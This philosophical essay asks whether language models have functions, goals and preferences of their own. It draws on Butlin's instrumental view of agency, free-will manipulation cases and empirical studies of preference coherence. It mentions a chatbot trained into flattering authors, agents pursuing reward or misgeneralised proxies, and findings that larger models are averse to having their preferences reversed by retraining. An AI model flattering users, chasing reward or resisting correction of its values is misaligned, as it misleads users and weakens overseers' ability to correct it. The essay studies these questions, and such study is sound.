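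### One chatbot and three standards

Suppose a developer builds a chatbot to be an honest assistant. Raters often prefer replies that praise the user's work, so training makes praise more common. A publisher then deploys the chatbot to tell authors what is wrong with their manuscripts. When an author sends in a dull novel, the chatbot calls it a masterpiece.

The chatbot has failed by the standard of its developer's intention, because the developer wanted honesty. But what a developer intended is not always clear. Ruyant argues in *What do Large Language Models Represent?* that a language model represents a class of appropriate text that its makers construct. They construct it partly by collecting ratings, and these ratings favoured praise. We can say that the chatbot failed only if we go by what the developer meant by "appropriate" and ignore some of the examples the developer used to train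 it.

Judged by its training history, the chatbot is performing one of its functions when it praises people. It praises them now because past praise earned higher scores. A blunt, accurate review might even be a malfunction. If other parts of training rewarded accuracy, the chatbot has two functions that conflict here. Theories that base functions on history allow such conflicts.

The chatbot has failed again by its deployment function, because the publisher uses it to find faults. If a game studio deployed the same chatbot to play a courtier who flatters a vain king, the same reply would be a success. The standard changes without any change inside the machine, as with Dennett's coin detector in Panama.

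The author and the publisher can base a complaint on what the developer promised or what the publisher wanted. Knowing what training rewarded is more useful for predicting whether the chatbot will praise the next dull novel.

The training history also supplies a purpose that the mere-tool argument leaves out. Neither the developer nor the publisher wanted praise for bad novels. The raters liked being praised, but they were only choosing between replies and need not have wanted anything for later users. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) defines an "agentic tool" as a system that can act with some autonomy while its objectives stay "grounded in human design and use". If training confers functions, design and use are not their only sources.

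### Tasks set in a prompt

Users constantly give chatbots tasks that nobody has set before. In an experiment that Goldstein and Levinstein describe, Patel and Pavlick (2022) gave the language model GPT-3 examples that matched the names of reddish colours with the numbers computers use for them. The model could then give suitable numbers for blues. Its weights did not change, so no training selected it for this task.

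Coelho Mollo and Millière tentatively suggest that something like learning happens while a model processes the examples in its prompt, and that this could give its temporary inner states a function. Millikan's account of derived proper functions offers a simpler explanation, because it allows a new item, such as a honeybee's dance for a new place, to get its function from the mechanism that produced it. If fine-tuning rewarded a chatbot for following many kinds of prompts, then one function of the mechanism that training shaped is to match the chatbot's activity to the prompt. The chatbot's activity on a new task then has the function of completing that task.

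In a model with only pre-training, the mechanism instead has the function of continuing text, so the model's list of colours has the function of continuing the list in a likely way. If the examples in the prompt contained mistakes, a continuation with similar mistakes might perform that function well.

A prompt can also set a task that the model cannot do. Dalla Riva argues that examples in a prompt do not let a model with frozen weights distinguish situations that it could not distinguish before. If the task depends on such a distinction, the chatbot's answer can have the function of completing the task and still fail, as a bee's dance does when it sends other bees to an empty field.

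Usually a task's function is derived in Searle's sense as well as Millikan's, because a person wrote the prompt and wants the result. But a function can be derived in Searle's sense alone, as when a user asks for a forged medical certificate and the chatbot writes one although its training rewarded refusing such requests. The certificate is for deceiving an employer, because the user wants it for that. The chatbot's training gave it no such function, and because that training favoured refusal, writing the certificate was a malfunction in Millikan's sense.

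## What turns a function into a goal

A heart has a function, so it can pump well or badly, but it has no goal. The same could be true of a trained network. A glacier moves rocks, but it can't do so well or badly because no standard applies to it. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) asks what a system needs, besides functions, to be an agent, meaning something that pursues goals. He amends a theory of Fred Dretske's and argues that goals come from a particular kind of learning.

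### Dretske's three conditions

Dretske held that an action is behaviour that thought governs. On his theory, an output of a system is an action if it meets three conditions:

1. The system has an internal state that correlates with some feature of its environment.
2. The system learns to produce the output when it is in that state.
3. It learns this partly because the state correlates with that feature.

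Suppose a bird's visual system enters a certain state when red pellets are in view. While exploring, the bird pecks at a pellet and likes the taste, and after a few such meals the state comes to cause pecking. This happens partly because the state correlates with red pellets. If it had occurred at random, pecking would seldom have brought food. Dretske says that the state now represents red pellets, and that the bird in effect believes they are in front of it.

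The third condition is needed because a thought can cause something without governing it. This happens when the thought's content makes no difference to the effect, just as a singer's high note can shatter a glass whatever the words mean. The bird meets the condition, since it pecks because of what its visual state is about.

The learning requirement excludes the thermostat, which has an internal state that correlates with low temperatures and turns on the heating, because engineers made that connection. The requirement also excludes the scarlet gilia, a plant that Dretske (1999) used as an example in *Machines, plants and animals*. Its flowers change colour at the height of summer, so something inside it must track the season, but evolution connected that internal state to the colour change.

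Dennett (1991), in *Ways of Establishing Harmony*, objected that it is unclear why learning should matter more than evolution or design. Suppose a chick hatches with a connection between seeing red pellets and pecking, because its ancestors survived by eating them. It pecks just as a bird that learned the connection does, and for a similar reason.

One reason to require learning is that plants and thermostats would otherwise count as agents. Butlin calls this reason simple but unsatisfying, because it shows that the requirement gives the answers we expect without showing why learning should matter. He adds that agents may need some independence from what their designers knew. A thermostat relies on its engineer's knowledge that cold rooms need heating, whereas the bird learns about the pellets for itself. Butlin admits that this does not fully justify the learning requirement, but he accepts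 the requirement for the sake of argument.

*Comments on can intelligence be artificial?* (1993) offers a further reason for doubt, which is that engineers might load a machine with internal states that represent nothing at first but are bound to become representations later. The machine would not need to acquire the states themselves by dealing with the world. Dretske went to the other extreme in 1993 and claimed that genuine artificial intelligence is impossible because an artificial thing cannot be a product of learning. Butlin finds this surprising, because Dretske had already discussed learning in artificial networks.

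### An image classifier that meets the conditions

AlexNet, a neural network from 2012, sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. During training, a certain pattern of activity inside it comes to correlate with photographs of pandas. Because of this correlation, gradient descent keeps the weights that connect the pattern to the label "panda". AlexNet therefore meets all three of Dretske's conditions.

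Butlin thinks this shows that the conditions are too weak, because AlexNet performs a function, as a heart does, but doesn't pursue anything. Someone could defend Dretske by accepting that AlexNet acts in some very slight sense, but the theory would then leave out a difference between a label and a chess move. We may explain why a chess player gave up her queen by citing a checkmate five moves later, but nothing that happens after AlexNet answers "panda" helps explain why it gave that answer.

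Butlin traces the difference to supervised learning, the method used to train AlexNet, in which the feedback gives the correct output for each input. AlexNet's outputs also do not affect its later inputs. Calling a panda a bear does not change which photograph comes next, so no label can be useful for what it makes possible later. Even if answering "panda" made the next photograph easier to classify, training would still compare each label only with the correct one for that photograph, so the advantage would not affect the weights.

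### Credit for what comes later

In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the system receives a reward instead of the correct answer, and its outputs affect what it encounters next. Butlin's main example is DQN, a 2015 system that learned to play Atari video games from the screen pixels and the score. In these games, an action that doesn't change the score may still be necessary to reach the part of the game with the most points.

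DQN uses a method called Q-learning. For each action in each state, the system estimates the total reward it can expect from then on. Nobody tells it the true value, so it corrects each estimate by using the next one:

new value = old value + learning rate × (reward + discount × best value in next state − old value)

The part in brackets is the temporal-difference error. The learning rate determines how much of the error each correction removes, and the discount makes later rewards count for less.

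Suppose a system starts in state 1, where it can take action *a* or action *c*. Action *a* earns nothing but leads to state 2, where action *b* earns 10 and ends the run. Action *c* earns 1 and ends the run. The discount factor is 0.9, the learning rate is 0.5, and every value starts at 0.

On the first run through *a* and *b*, the value of *a* stays at 0, because *a* brought no reward and led to a state whose value was still 0. The value of *b* rises to 0.5 × 10 = 5. On the second run, *a* leads to a state with a value of 5, so the value of *a* rises to 0.5 × (0.9 × 5) = 2.25. The value of *b* rises to 5 + 0.5 × (10 − 5) = 7.5.

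| Tries of each action | Value of *a* | Value of *b* | Value of *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 7.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 8.75 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 6.19 | 9.38 | 0.94 |

With more tries, *a* approaches 9 and *b* approaches 10, but *c* can never rise above 1. The system ends up preferring *a* because of what it makes possible, even though *a* itself earns nothing.

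After one try of each action, *c* has a higher value than *a*. A system that always took the action with the highest value would then choose *c* forever, so training programs make systems sometimes try other actions.

Setting the discount to 0 removes the effect. The value of *a* then stays at 0 however often the system tries it, and the system learns to choose *c*. With a discount of 0.9, but not 0, the learning process has *instrumental sensitivity*, because it reinforces outputs for what they make possible later as well as for their immediate score.

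Learning from reward is therefore not enough for instrumental sensitivity. Butlin makes the same point with multi-armed bandit problems, in which a system must learn which of several levers gives the most reward. Pulling one lever does not change what any lever will do next, so he says systems built for these problems are not generally agents.

Systems that don't use Q-learning can also be instrumentally sensitive. Monte Carlo control plays a whole run, records the total reward that followed each action, and averages these totals over many runs. With the same discount, it would credit *a* with 9 after a single run, without recording where *a* leads. Another system, R-Max, keeps tables of where each action leads and what reward each state brings, and uses them to work out the best sequence of actions. Butlin counts all three kinds of system as agents because the consequences of their outputs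 affect which outputs they come to produce.

### Functions for parts and goals for wholes

Butlin calls his theory the instrumental view. It says that something is an agent if and only if:

- It responds to some inputs with particular outputs, and learning helps to explain why it does.
- This learning process is sensitive to instrumental value. It makes use of information about how outputs affect later inputs, and its function is to promote a particular kind of feedback over a whole series of interactions.

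Butlin ends his argument by explaining how such a history could set standards for a system's behaviour. He accepts Shea's view that learning from feedback, like natural selection, can give a feature a function. Both processes need something with changeable features, such as a population or a network, that receives inputs from an environment and produces outputs that affect it. Feedback then determines which features last. AlexNet's weights can have functions in this way.

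A goal requires more specific feedback. The system has to receive the next input as well as a reward, and use what it learns about the connection between them to make greater reward more likely. Once it does, we can explain *a* by its contribution to the 10 points that come later. Butlin attributes the goal to the whole system because that is what interacts with the environment over a sequence of steps. Any system with a goal in this sense has parts with functions, but many things with such parts have no goals.

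Butlin suggests testing his view against biology, but does not do so. The view would gain support if it implied that most animals are agents and that most plants, populations and organs are not.

His second condition also requires the learning process to have a function of its own. He says that every real learning process gets one from natural selection or from designers. So even if a game-playing system learns for itself that *a* is worth choosing, its goal depends partly on what engineers built the training program to do. A defender of the mere-tool argument might cite this dependence to deny that the goal is the system's own, but would need a separate argument for that conclusion.

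### Copies, frozen systems and planners

Suppose engineers record what a trained game player does in every state and use the records as labels to train a second network. For the two-state game, the labels would be "choose *a*" in state 1 and "choose *b*" in state 2. The copy behaves exactly like the original, but Butlin says it is not an agent. Its training did not depend on where *a* leads, so it would have learned to choose *a* just as readily from the same labels if *a* had led nowhere. The usefulness of *a* explains the copy's behaviour only because it explains the labels.

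But the whole process that produced the copy includes the original's learning, which was sensitive to instrumental value. Butlin must therefore mean that only the copy's own learning counts. This is reasonable, since a child who has memorised a grandmaster's moves may not know what any of them is for.

The verdict is less convincing for copies that do more than repeat their teachers. A comment quoted in *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, an online discussion among AI safety researchers, points out that the world is too large and chaotic for anyone to write out a full plan. To succeed at long tasks in situations its teacher never met, a copy would need some way of finding steps that work. It would be odd to deny that such a copy had a goal merely because it learned from labels. Others in the discussion reply that a system can achieve long-run goals even if none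 of its main components wants anything, as seems common in corporations.

Butlin says that a system whose weights are frozen after training is still an agent, because its outputs still result from the right kind of learning. He considers the alternative view that agents are things that *can* learn in this way, which implies that an untrained system choosing at random is already an agent and stops being one when its weights are frozen. Butlin prefers to start with actions and ask what caused them, so on his account a system becomes an agent gradually, as learning explains more of its outputs. He accepts that Swampman, who has no history, would not be an agent at first.

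Freezing matters if the world changes. Suppose someone blocks the way to state 2, so that *a* now ends the run and earns nothing. A system that is still learning halves its value for *a* with every try, so after four tries the value has fallen from 9 to about 0.56. If *c* is worth about 1, the system now prefers *c*. The frozen system and the supervised copy keep choosing *a* forever. The thermostat likewise closes its switch even if someone has disconnected the boiler, which was a reason to deny that it had a goal.

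R-Max would do better. Once its table recorded that *a* leads nowhere, it would calculate 0 for *a* and 1 for *c*, and switch to *c* without further tries.

A system can choose an output "for what it brings about" in two ways. Either such outputs brought good results during training, or the system predicts what the output will lead to when it chooses. Butlin's test requires only the first. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) treats the ability to model the outcomes of one's possible actions as the essential property of an agent. By that standard, R-Max is a good candidate for an agent, but a bare table of values is not. A supervised copy could qualify if it had learned to model outcomes.

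Butlin objects that theories based on present reasoning cannot easily distinguish DQN from AlexNet, since neither reasons much about what to output. A defender could answer that the two really are alike in this respect once their weights are frozen. Butlin's later paper, *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023), leaves room for grades of agency. It argues that reinforcement learning systems satisfy plausible conditions for minimal agency, and that those which use a model to search ahead may also act for reasons.

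Planning programs are a harder case for Butlin. Suppose programmers give a robot a map and a destination, and it searches for the shortest route. It chooses each turn because of where that turn leads, so it seems to direct its behaviour towards an outcome. But it has learned nothing, so by Butlin's test it is not an agent. He says that planners have little autonomy, which is true, but that seems a better reason to deny that the robot chose its destination than to deny that it is trying to get there. His verdict depends on the learning requirement he took from Dretske, and Dennett's objection applies fully to that requirement.

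### Language models before and after reinforcement learning

In 2022, the best-known language models had learned mainly by predicting the next word in existing text. Butlin argued that year that a model with only this pre-training is not an agent. Its predictions do not change the text it reads, so it cannot learn to produce a word because of what that word makes possible. *Instrumentality makes agents agenty*, an essay on AI alignment, likewise argues that if training grades each prediction immediately, a predictor has no apparent incentive to take steps that help only later.

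Butlin argues that pre-training never rewarded these models for using an ability to plan ahead. This is easy to miss because a model that people use to write a paragraph adds each word to its own input before choosing the next, so planning ahead would be useful. A pre-trained model is in some ways like the supervised copy, since it learns to reproduce what people wrote, and people often write with goals in mind.

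Some translation programs use a method called beam search to compare several possible sentences before choosing one. Butlin doesn't count this as agency, because the whole sentence is the output and the program doesn't select it for its effect on later inputs. He is more open to counting a chatbot as an agent if it could predict how a user would respond to a remark, judge which responses would be better, and choose its remarks accordingly.

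*Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, a set of university lecture slides, summarises a later paper in which Butlin revised his test. Something is now an agent if it can produce outputs that its sensitivity to instrumental value may explain. It has this sensitivity if it uses information about goals to change itself in ways that make it better at reaching them over several steps. The paper reaches four verdicts:

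- **Chatbots without fine-tuning** are borderline. They may learn from the text of a prompt, but perhaps not systematically enough.
- **Chatbots with reinforcement learning from people's ratings** are agents, with a reservation. An early word in a reply can earn credit for how the reply turns out, but training scores replies to single prompts, not whole conversations.
- **Generative agents** are agents. In one experiment, 25 simulated characters lived in a virtual town, each run by a language model with a store of memories and a list of goals. One had the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, and it invited other characters and coordinated the event.
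- **Reflexion**, a system that evaluates its own attempts and uses the results in later ones, is clearly an agent.

The last two systems can learn and improve even when the language model's weights are frozen, by adding to a memory that the model reads later.

Since then, developers have begun to train the weights themselves on long tasks. *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (Cui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a move from specialised agents in narrow environments to language models that learn long-term planning and multi-step decision-making.

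Suppose a model is learning to repair software. It adds a line that prints the value of a variable, reads the result, then finds and corrects the fault, and the code passes its tests only after that correction. Printing the variable didn't itself repair the code, just as action *a* didn't itself earn a reward. If training rewards the whole successful attempt, it makes the printing step more likely because that step led to a successful repair, much as Monte Carlo control would. Butlin's 2022 reason for saying that language models are not agents does not apply to this model, and his test implies that the model has a goal.

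It is less clear how many of the model's outputs this goal explains. During pre-training, the model may have learned from programmers' writing to print variables, and reinforcement learning may only have strengthened the habit. Butlin's view that agency comes gradually fits this case. The more a habit depends on the reward that followed it, the better the goal explains that habit.

A training history can show that a model had the opportunity to acquire a goal, but not how consistently it pursues that goal. Everitt and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured how fully models use their abilities towards a given goal. For example, a model would be less than fully goal-directed if it counted accurately when counting was the whole task but guessed the number when counting was one step in a longer task. They tested models from Google DeepMind,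 OpenAI and Anthropic and found that most were not fully goal-directed. A model's goal-directedness was fairly consistent across tasks, differed from its task performance, and changed only moderately with motivational prompts. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results may not hold for models with more training on long tasks.

Such a test measures something different from Butlin's. A supervised copy could score highly by using all its abilities towards a goal, and a reinforcement learner with bad habits could score poorly. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) also warns against equating the completion of long tasks with agency, though it accepts that such tasks give researchers more behaviour to assess. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) examines models' internal representations as well as their behaviour. If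 a model represents the outcome and uses that representation to choose its next step, that is better evidence of a goal than success alone.

### What a system was trained for and what it wants

The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo distinguishes what a system was selected or designed to do well from the system's own goals. Insects maintain complex societies because they evolved the necessary instincts, but no ant needs to have the goal of maintaining a colony. Ngo says the same is true of image classifiers and probably of AlphaStar and OpenAI Five, two systems trained by reinforcement learning to play video games very well. They could play well without understanding what they were selected for or how their moves helped.

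Butlin's test counts game players of this kind as agents. He and Ngo seem to disagree because Ngo requires more of a goal than Butlin does. For Ngo, a system is goal-directed to the extent that it understands its own effect on the world, considers a wide range of plans, and chooses between them by their outcomes, among other things. Butlin says he isn't describing what it is for a person to have a goal in mind. His account identifies systems whose training could make them pursue something, and it gives a standard for judging their actions.

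Butlin's standard may not describe what a system will go on to pursue. Suppose an agent learns to find cheese in a maze, and the cheese is always in the top right corner during training. Going to the corner and going to the cheese earn the same reward, so training does not favour either. If someone then moves the cheese, the agent may still run to the corner. By Butlin's standard it has failed, because its learning process had the function of increasing reward, but in Ngo's terms it may have achieved its goal.

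At least in small systems, researchers seem able to learn something about what an agent pursues from its present structure, without reconstructing its history. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent?* reports small sets of weights that determine which rewards its agent maximises. It also cites a 2023 study of a maze-solving agent by Mini and colleagues, who found signs that the agent internally represented a feature that only partly matched the true goal. They could alter the agent's behaviour by changing that representation.

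Larger systems have more possible goals. AI 2027's *AI Goals Forecast* lists several that reinforcement learning might give an imagined future system. The system might acquire the goals its developers intended, proxies that went with high reward in training, or a desire for reward itself, since trying to get rewarded is arguably the strategy that training reinforces most. The forecast notes, as evidence against this last possibility, that people don't generally turn out this way, with drug addicts perhaps the closest comparison. It is also unclear what a system that wanted only reward would do where it plainly could not get any. Systems with any of these goals could pass Butlin's test and behave identically throughout training.

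A system may also have a goal without having a desire. *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?* reports that Butlin uses the philosopher Warren Quinn's example of a man whose state of mind makes him turn on every radio he sees, although he sees no value in doing so. He behaves as though he wanted the radios on, but it is doubtful that he does. Butlin concludes that desires not only combine with beliefs to cause behaviour but also figure in reasoning about what to do, and that people acquire and revise them in ways that tend to make them fit together. He thinks the characters in the virtual town are agents but probably do not have desires, because their designers fixed their goals and the characters reflect on their memories but not on those goals.

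### Whether agency depends on the frame of reference

Butlin assumes that there is a fact about whether a given system is an agent. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that the answer always depends on a reference frame, meaning a set of choices that whoever assesses the system has to make. They start from four conditions for agency, namely that a system has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its outputs to pursue that goal. They argue that each condition involves a choice:

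- **Boundary.** The physicist Niels Bohr observed that a stick in someone's hand can count as part of the person or as part of the surroundings. With a learning system, one could count the whole neural network and its random-number generator as the agent, or only the network's last few layers.
- **Source of action.** A wall that falls when a wrecking ball hits it doesn't seem to be the source of its fall. But whether a causal model identifies something as an agent depends on which variables the modeller includes.
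- **Goal.** A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees can count as having the goal of setting it to 20 degrees. A rock can count as having the goal of rolling downhill. Any behaviour at all is also consistent with a reward of 0 for everything, so behaviour alone never determines the goal.
- **Adaptivity.** A fixed policy, which always gives the same output for the same input, counts as adaptive if any change of output will do. It does not count if adapting means changing how the system responds to the same input.

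Butlin offers a partial answer about goals. The broken thermostat problem arises when someone tries to infer a goal from behaviour, but he looks at how the behaviour came about. In the two-state game, the training program contains the rewards of 10 and 1, and the value of *a* would not have risen if every reward had been 0. He also gives a reason for calling a frozen system an agent, and this reason does not depend on whether a fixed policy is adaptive.

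But his answer involves a choice of the kind Abel and colleagues describe, since he considers a system's history, while *Agency as a functional kind* considers its present abilities. His verdict on the supervised copy also depends on what counts as the system. The learning ignored instrumental value if the system is the copy alone, but not if it includes the game player that supplied the labels.

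Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, which goes too far if it means that no frame is better than another. They mention that one could choose frames by how well they help us predict or explain behaviour. By that measure, treating a rock as a falling object is better than treating it as something that wants to reach the bottom of a hill. Choosing a frame also does not determine what we will find, just as choosing to measure a train's speed relative to the ground does not determine how fast it is going. Once we specify a system and a kind of learning, whether the system went through that learning is a matter of fact.

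Whether a chatbot passes Butlin's tests can depend on what counts as part of the chatbot. The term might mean a set of frozen weights, or those weights together with a memory and a program that keeps running them. Weights that have only been pre-trained fail his 2022 test, but a larger system that contains them can pass his later one.

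## Whether a goal installed by others can be a system's own

Suppose a system passes a test like Butlin's, so it does pursue a goal, and its developers deliberately trained that goal into it. Someone could still say that the goal belongs to the developers and the system only carries it out. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether the same is true of people whose values someone else planted in them.

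Most philosophers who have asked whether values installed by others can be a person's own were arguing about free will. Compatibilists hold that people can act freely, and be responsible for what they do, even if earlier causes determine everything that happens. Their opponents describe a manipulator who gives a person new values, and ask how she differs from the rest of us, who did not choose the causes of our values either. In answering, both sides say what makes a value someone's own.

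McKenna (2012), in *Moral Responsibility, Manipulation Arguments, and History*, quotes the philosopher Robert Kane on Walden Two, the community in a novel by the psychologist B. F. Skinner. Its members can do whatever they want, because they have been conditioned since childhood to want only what they can have. Kane says that their wills are not "their own", because their conditioners created their purposes. His reasoning is close to the mere-tool argument, applied to people.

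### Structure and history

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt denied that it matters how a person came to have a desire. People have desires about their own desires, as when an addict craves a drug and wishes he didn't. For Frankfurt, a desire is a person's own if he is wholeheartedly behind it and it fits reasonably well with the rest of his attitudes. Even if a manipulator gave someone a whole new character, that person would be responsible for what he then did. Frankfurt's reason is that we all get our characters from circumstances we did not control, so what matters is the kind of person someone is now.

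A structural test of ownership depends only on how the agent is now. A goal passes if it is stable, fits the agent's other attitudes, and is one the agent still endorses after thinking it over. A historical test also depends on how the agent acquired the goal. McKenna compares structural ownership to size and historical ownership to sunburn. Two things with the same measurements are the same size whatever their past, but a burn is a sunburn only if the sun caused it, even if it looks exactly like a burn from another source.

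The philosopher Alfred Mele argued for a historical test with the case of two philosophers, Ann and Beth. Ann works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and loves it. Beth is equally talented, but after years of careful thought she values many things above philosophy. Their dean wants her to be more like Ann. He hires psychologists to find out what drives Ann, and brainwashers who erase Beth's competing values overnight and give her Ann's. Beth is surprised by her new zest for work, but on reflection she decides that her old life must have gone stale and wholeheartedly embraces the new one.

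Beth now passes every structural test that Ann passes, yet many people think that only Ann's devotion to philosophy is her own. Mele concludes that "free agency is in some way history-bound". Roughly, he proposes that someone does not act freely if she acts on values that she cannot shed and that she acquired by means that bypassed her ability to assess, endorse and sustain them. This negative condition only rules out one kind of past. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza instead require a positive history, in which the agent has come to see herself, on good evidence, as a fair target of praise and blame.

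McKenna does not commit himself to either side, but he offers Frankfurt's defenders some replies. The brainwashers wronged Beth, and she is not responsible for becoming the person she now is, though Ann may be responsible for becoming who she is. We might be confusing these facts with the separate question of whether Beth now acts freely.

The first reply does not cover every case. *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1* (De Marco and Cyr, 2024) describes Natalie, a kind woman whose values change when a strange electromagnetic storm passes over her house. She wakes up wanting to kill her neighbour and, after thinking about it, does so. If her new desire seems as alien to her as Beth's zest for work, the reason would be that she lost her old values without any say, since nobody wronged her or planned the change. A storm can cause that loss as well as a dean can.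 The mere-tool argument objects to goals that come from people, so it needs a different reason.

### People designed from the start

A trained network is more like Ernie, another of Mele's characters, than like Beth. Diana, a goddess, wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She knows the state of the universe and its deterministic laws, so she can build a fertilised egg that will grow into Ernie, who will bring the event about. Ernie grows up in the ordinary way and does what Diana planned.

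De Marco and Cyr point out that a test like Mele's cannot distinguish Ernie from anyone else in a deterministic world. Diana finished her work before he was born, so he had no capacities for her to bypass. Anyone who thinks Ernie's goals are not his own must either find another difference between him and those people or accept that their goals are not their own either.

The philosopher Derk Pereboom takes the second course. In each of his four cases, Professor Plum reasons selfishly and decides to kill someone called White:

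1. Neuroscientists press a button just before Plum starts to reason, which makes his reasoning selfish enough to produce the decision.
2. They programmed him in advance to reason in this way.
3. Nobody programmed him, but he grew up in a selfish society that trained him to reason in this way.
4. He came to reason in this way through ordinary causes in a deterministic world.

Plum does not seem responsible in Pereboom's first case. Pereboom argues that no two neighbouring cases differ in any way that matters, so Plum is not responsible in the fourth case either. McKenna starts instead from the fourth case, where Plum is an ordinary person. He argues that an open-minded person has no decisive reason to deny that this Plum is responsible, and that if the cases really are alike, she should be equally undecided about the first.

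Neither direction of reasoning supports the mere-tool argument. If Pereboom is right, implanted goals are no worse than the goals people have in any deterministic world. If one starts instead from the view that ordinary people's goals are their own, adding a designer does not change that.

The argument may fail at its first step. *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* (2025) argues that the first case differs from ordinary causation because a person under such direct control is no longer acting intentionally. Altering a network while it runs differs from training it in a similar way. The researchers who changed the numbers inside Othello-GPT as it ran, and so changed its next prediction, were pressing a button like the one in the first case. Training is more like the programming in the second case or the upbringing in the third, since it shapes how the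 network will respond to inputs that nobody has yet chosen.

### A network with nothing to bypass

Before training, a network has no values and no ability to assess any, so its first training cannot bypass that ability. McKenna's example of an agent without a past is Suzie Instant, whom a god creates as a healthy thirty-year-old with firm values and a full set of false memories. The same god also makes Suzie Normal, who grows from an egg and at thirty is exactly like Suzie Instant. Both face the same choice and make it for the same reasons. McKenna says that if Suzie Normal acts freely, it seems arbitrary to deny that Suzie Instant does merely because she was created in an instant instead of developing over thirty years.

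On Frankfurt's test, only a network's present structure matters, not its origin. A newly trained network's values meet Mele's negative condition, as Ernie's do. But this is a very weak point in the network's favour, because the makers of a thermostat did not bypass anything either. The condition can rule out ownership of a goal but cannot establish it. A newly trained network fails Fischer and Ravizza's positive condition, as Suzie Instant does, because it has not come to see itself as a fair target of blame.

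Fine-tuning is harder to classify. It looks a little like bypassing, because a pre-trained network can already produce competent arguments about what is worth doing, and fine-tuning changes its weights regardless of their conclusions. But a pre-trained network will argue for almost any view, depending on the text it is continuing, so it has nothing much like the values that Beth had refined over many years.

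The closest parallel to Beth is a finished chatbot with settled preferences that its developers retrain. Suppose it has come to favour flattery, can assess that preference and endorses it, and its developers then train it to prefer honesty instead. Mele's test concerns whether a value is the system's own, not whether it is good, so honesty would be the alien value, odd as that sounds. Mele also imagines brainwashers who turn Chuck, a man who enjoys killing, into someone kind. Many people would be glad of Chuck's later good deeds but give him no credit for them.

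### Measuring whether preferences hang together

The retraining example assumes that chatbots have settled preferences, and researchers have tried to find out whether they do. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they preferred. The pairs came from a list of 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". The researchers asked about each pair many times, presenting the outcomes in both orders.

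They then looked for a utility for each outcome, a number that would account for the choices. In their model, an outcome's utility varies from one occasion to the next around a mean μ with variance σ². The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. If *x* has mean 1, *y* has mean 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84% of the time. The better such numbers predict choices that the researchers did not use to calculate them, the more coherent the preferences are.

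Larger models had more coherent preferences. One measure was how often a model preferred one outcome to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. Random choices would produce such a cycle in a quarter of all triples, while the largest models produced one in fewer than 1%. The utilities also predicted some answers to open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

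Another experiment comes closer to Frankfurt's desires about desires. Mazeika and colleagues added outcomes in which the model's preference between two things would later be reversed. Larger models showed more aversion to these reversals, ranking them lower when the preference at stake was stronger. The researchers say this does not indicate that the models actively resist changes to their values. The researchers also changed a model's preferences to match those of a simulated assembly of US citizens, and the new preferences carried over to new scenarios.

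### When the question changes

A preference that depends on the wording of the question is not very stable. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) put 180 survey questions to five leading models of the time. They reversed the order of the possible answers, or asked for an answer's number instead of its text. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often moved a model's answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between people's answers in different countries.

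In another experiment, models compared 600 pairs of job application letters that expressed opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. When the models had to give reasons before rating the letters, their ratings changed significantly on three of the six value dimensions. Writing down reasons is only a rough substitute for reflection, but a preference that changes whenever a system has to give reasons for it would not hold up well under reflection.

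Khan and colleagues also re-examined the finding in *Utility Engineering* that GPT-4o seemed to value lives in some countries far more than in others. When they offered GPT-4o a neutral answer, it chose "No preference" for every pair of the 11 countries. Without that option, the uneven preferences returned. The researchers take this as a sign that the method produced the preferences. That may be too strong, since a model with no leaning would have no reason to favour the same countries repeatedly. GPT-4o may have had a weak leaning towards some countries and a stronger tendency to treat lives as equal, which prevailed whenever the question allowed it. If so, equal treatment is more plausibly its considered view.

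*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) varied the task during which models chose between outcomes. Five models made over 1.2 million choices, either with no stated task or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The overall ranking of 50 outcomes hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between settings, but 60.8% of the outcomes moved significantly in the ranking between at least two settings. The rates at which models traded one outcome for another changed more, and for the median pair of outcomes, the largest rate was 2.47 times the smallest.

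In a related test on countries, changing the task significantly altered the choices of one model, Llama 3.3 70B, in 37% of comparisons. Rewording the question did so in 10%, and changing the randomness of its output did so in 5%, so the effect of the task is not just noise.

The effect could still be on something other than the model's preferences. A speechwriter can choose different words for a trade union and for a bank without changing her own politics. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate a change in a model's preferences from a change in what it infers its user expects.

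A model might also have several sets of preferences. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) finds that no single ranking can explain models' choices, but that a mixture of rankings, each consistent in itself, often predicts them better. Suppose a model answers from one of three rankings, each a third of the time:

- art, biology, chess
- biology, chess, art
- chess, art, biology

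The chatbot will then choose art over biology two-thirds of the time, biology over chess two-thirds of the time, and chess over art two-thirds of the time. Its overall preferences are circular, although none of the individual rankings is. We could ask whether a goal fits with the others in the same ranking, but "the chatbot's own goal" might not refer to any one thing.

### Choosing a task and then doing it

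In most of these experiments, a model's choice has no consequences for it. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026), however, 20 models had to choose between tasks and then start on the one they had chosen.

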